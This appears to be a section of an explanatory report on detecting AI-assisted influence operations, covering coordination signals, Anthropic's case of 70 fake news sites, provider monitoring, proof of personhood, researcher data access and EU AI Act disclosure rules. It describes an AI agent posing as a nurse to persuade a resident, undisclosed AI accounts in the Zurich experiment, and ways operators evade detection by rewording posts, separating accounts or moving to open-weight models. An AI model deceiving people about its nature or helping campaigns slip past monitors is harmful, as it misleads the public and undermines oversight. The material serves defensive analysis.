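Coordination detection compares accounts with one another. Typically, software connects two accounts when they do the same unusual thing at nearly the same time, such as sharing an obscure link, then looks for tightly connected groups. Having a model write each post hides shared phrases but doesn't change the timing, links or infrastructure. Li and colleagues found that model-run accounts on Chirper were well camouflaged individually but still had recognisable features as a group.

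The 70 invented news sites that published almost identical articles about Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes show how this works. Anthropic describes several connections between sites that looked like independent local newsrooms:

- The operators registered the web addresses from France within ten weeks in mid-2025.
- All the sites ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment, meaning one installation of the software that publishes them.
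- Most of the fake accounts that commented on the articles dated from June and July 2025, when the sites were also being set up.

The deployment was the most important connection because it tied the sites to one operator's account. Anthropic published the deployment's identifier so other companies could look for it too. If Claude had reworded the articles so that no two shared a sentence, a text matcher would have found nothing, but the deployment and registration dates would still have revealed the network.

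The three-minute coincidence is weaker evidence than it seems, because newsrooms don't publish at random times of day. If they did, each site would have a 3 in 1,440 chance of publishing in a particular three-minute window, and two independent sites would both do so about 4 times in a million. When a news agency sends out a report, many of its subscribers may post it within minutes in the same words. Local papers with the same owner may also share articles and servers. The 70 sites were suspicious because they combined shared control with invented journalists and a hidden owner.

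Breaking news also makes ordinary users post at the same time. If the council announced a fault at the treatment works, hundreds of residents might post about the water within minutes. A fair test compares suspicious accounts with other people discussing the same event, not with their own activity on a quiet day.

Real activists are harder to distinguish. Forty residents could agree to post a suggested message at eight o'clock the night before a council vote. Their wording and timing might match the scripted bot's exactly, and they really would be coordinating. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* notes that synchronised peaks of activity can come from scheduling software or people working together, so timing can't show that machines are involved.

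Evidence of who controls the accounts is more useful here. The residents would mostly log in from forty different phones, and each account would have its own history of unrelated posts. But some residents might post from the same community centre and appear to share an internet connection. Acting on one shared feature could silence a real protest, so platforms should require several kinds of evidence and let people appeal.

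Detecting a campaign from patterns across accounts also requires enough accounts to show a pattern. The agent that wrote to Dana might be one of only two or three accounts, too few to stand out. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView learned about the Zurich experiment from the researchers, after the accounts had been posting for months.

### What model providers can see

Some of the exposed operations showed that a model provider can catch a campaign at the planning stage, before a platform has any posts to examine. A provider can also see repetition that readers can't, because operators who vary their posts may still reuse their instructions. Duplicate matching could therefore work on prompts after it has stopped working on posts. Anthropic found files of political guidance that appeared almost word for word in hundreds of sessions, as well as software that called Claude in fixed batches. The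 operators of the 70 sites always asked for the same output format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article.

Repeated instructions are common in honest work too. Newsrooms and advertising agencies use templates, and in two of Anthropic's cases a working advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its normal business. So a provider has to find signs of deception, such as fake identities, not just large amounts of political writing.

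A provider can't follow messages after they leave its system, and it sometimes needs outside help to find an operation. Anthropic's investigation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian activity in Africa.

None of this works for open-weight models, which operators can download and run privately. Better monitoring by commercial providers gives operators a reason to switch to them, so the operations that providers catch may become less representative of operations overall.

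Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. An opposition party in a repressive country might ask a model for fifty versions of a slogan, much as the Kenyan operator asked for batches of fifty tweets. To tell the two apart, the provider may have to examine drafts and plans that the party has good reason to keep secret.

### What wording hides and what it doesn't

The table applies each signal to the two accounts in the water story. It assumes that the filter seller runs both from one server.

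| Signal | What it depends on | Scripted bot's forty posts | Agent's reply to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate matching | Wording | Easy to catch | Misses it |
| AI-text classifier | Wording | Little use, since a person wrote the template | Unreliable on one short message |
| Watermark | Wording and choice of model | None to find | Reply probably too short |
| Account history | Age and past activity | Useful if the account is new | Useful if the account is new |
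| Shared server or login device | Control of several accounts | Could link it to the agent | Could link it to the bot |
| Provider's records | Use of a commercial model | None to find | Useful unless the model is downloaded |

AI-composed text mainly defeats detection signals that depend on wording. Signals that arise because one operator controls many accounts are weakened much less, and they should get stronger as an operation grows, because each new account is another chance to make a mistake. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping accounts separate, but that takes money and effort. Small operations are harder to catch this way. They can't make a claim look widely popular, but they can still hold a long, persuasive conversation with one person.

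### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is meant to make fake accounts hard to create in large numbers. An issuer checks that each applicant is a distinct human being, for instance by using an identity document or an eye scan, and gives each person one credential. Software then turns the credential into a different code for every website. A well-designed system lets a website's operators detect when two accounts belong to the same person without revealing who that person is or what they do elsewhere.

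An operator who wanted 1,000 verified accounts would then need 1,000 people's credentials. Some people would sell or lend theirs, so the system would make a fake crowd more expensive but not impossible. It would do little to protect Dana from the nurse, because the filter seller is a real person who could honestly verify one account and then use it to send messages written by a model. The credential would show that a human holds the account, but readers might wrongly take it as a sign that the nurse exists.

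Some of the harm from verification would fall on honest people who have reason to fear their government. A badly designed system, or an issuer under political pressure, could link a pseudonym to a real name. People without identity documents might be unable to take part. If platforms made verification optional but showed unverified posts to fewer people, anonymous speakers would have to give up some of their audience to keep their privacy.

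### Access to platform data

Outside researchers can check a platform's decisions only if they can see the relevant data. Trokhymovych and colleagues say platforms are making it harder to get information about accounts beyond their posts. These restrictions push researchers towards text, which is the weakest evidence because it is what language models disguise best. Dawkins and colleagues took human-written tweets from collections that researchers had made before Twitter began charging for access.

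The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to some of their data. Login addresses and device records are among the best evidence that the same people run a group of accounts, but they are also among the most private data, and sharing them would expose real users along with fake ones. A reasonable compromise might be to let researchers run their tests inside the platform's own systems and take away only the results. They should also be able to examine accounts that the platform cleared or restored, because a list of confirmed fakes doesn't show how many real people the platform wrongly removed.

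### Disclosure law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies and other organisations to disclose certain uses of AI. Most of its rules took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment gave companies until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, such as watermarks, to the output of systems already on the market (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). That deadline has passed. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

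Article 50 also requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give bots on social networks as an example of such systems. If the filter seller built the agent and used it on people in the EU without telling them it was a machine, the seller would probably have broken this rule.

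Several gaps matter for influence operations. Under the guidelines, a reader isn't interacting directly with an AI system if an operator copies a model's reply and posts it personally. A separate rule requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An invented editor presumably can't take that responsibility, but a regulator would first have to discover that the editor doesn't exist.

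Open-source AI systems must follow Article 50, but a downloadable model that isn't yet part of a complete system doesn't have to. Platforms that only host other people's posts don't have to label those posts under this law, though the Commission encourages the platforms to preserve existing labels and marks.

The law applies to operators outside the EU if they intend their output for people inside it. But the threat of a European fine is unlikely to make someone running a secret campaign from abroad disclose it. The rules are more likely to affect commercial AI companies and agencies with customers and assets in the EU. They also give authorities grounds for a penalty once someone has traced an operation, but tracing still depends mostly on the other methods.

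Disclosure can also conflict with anonymity. Under the Commission's guidelines, an AI agent that deals with people should reveal that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The second fact would be more useful to Dana, because it would lead her to the filter seller. But a dissident who used an agent to answer questions under a pseudonym would have to give up the pseudonym or stop using the agent.
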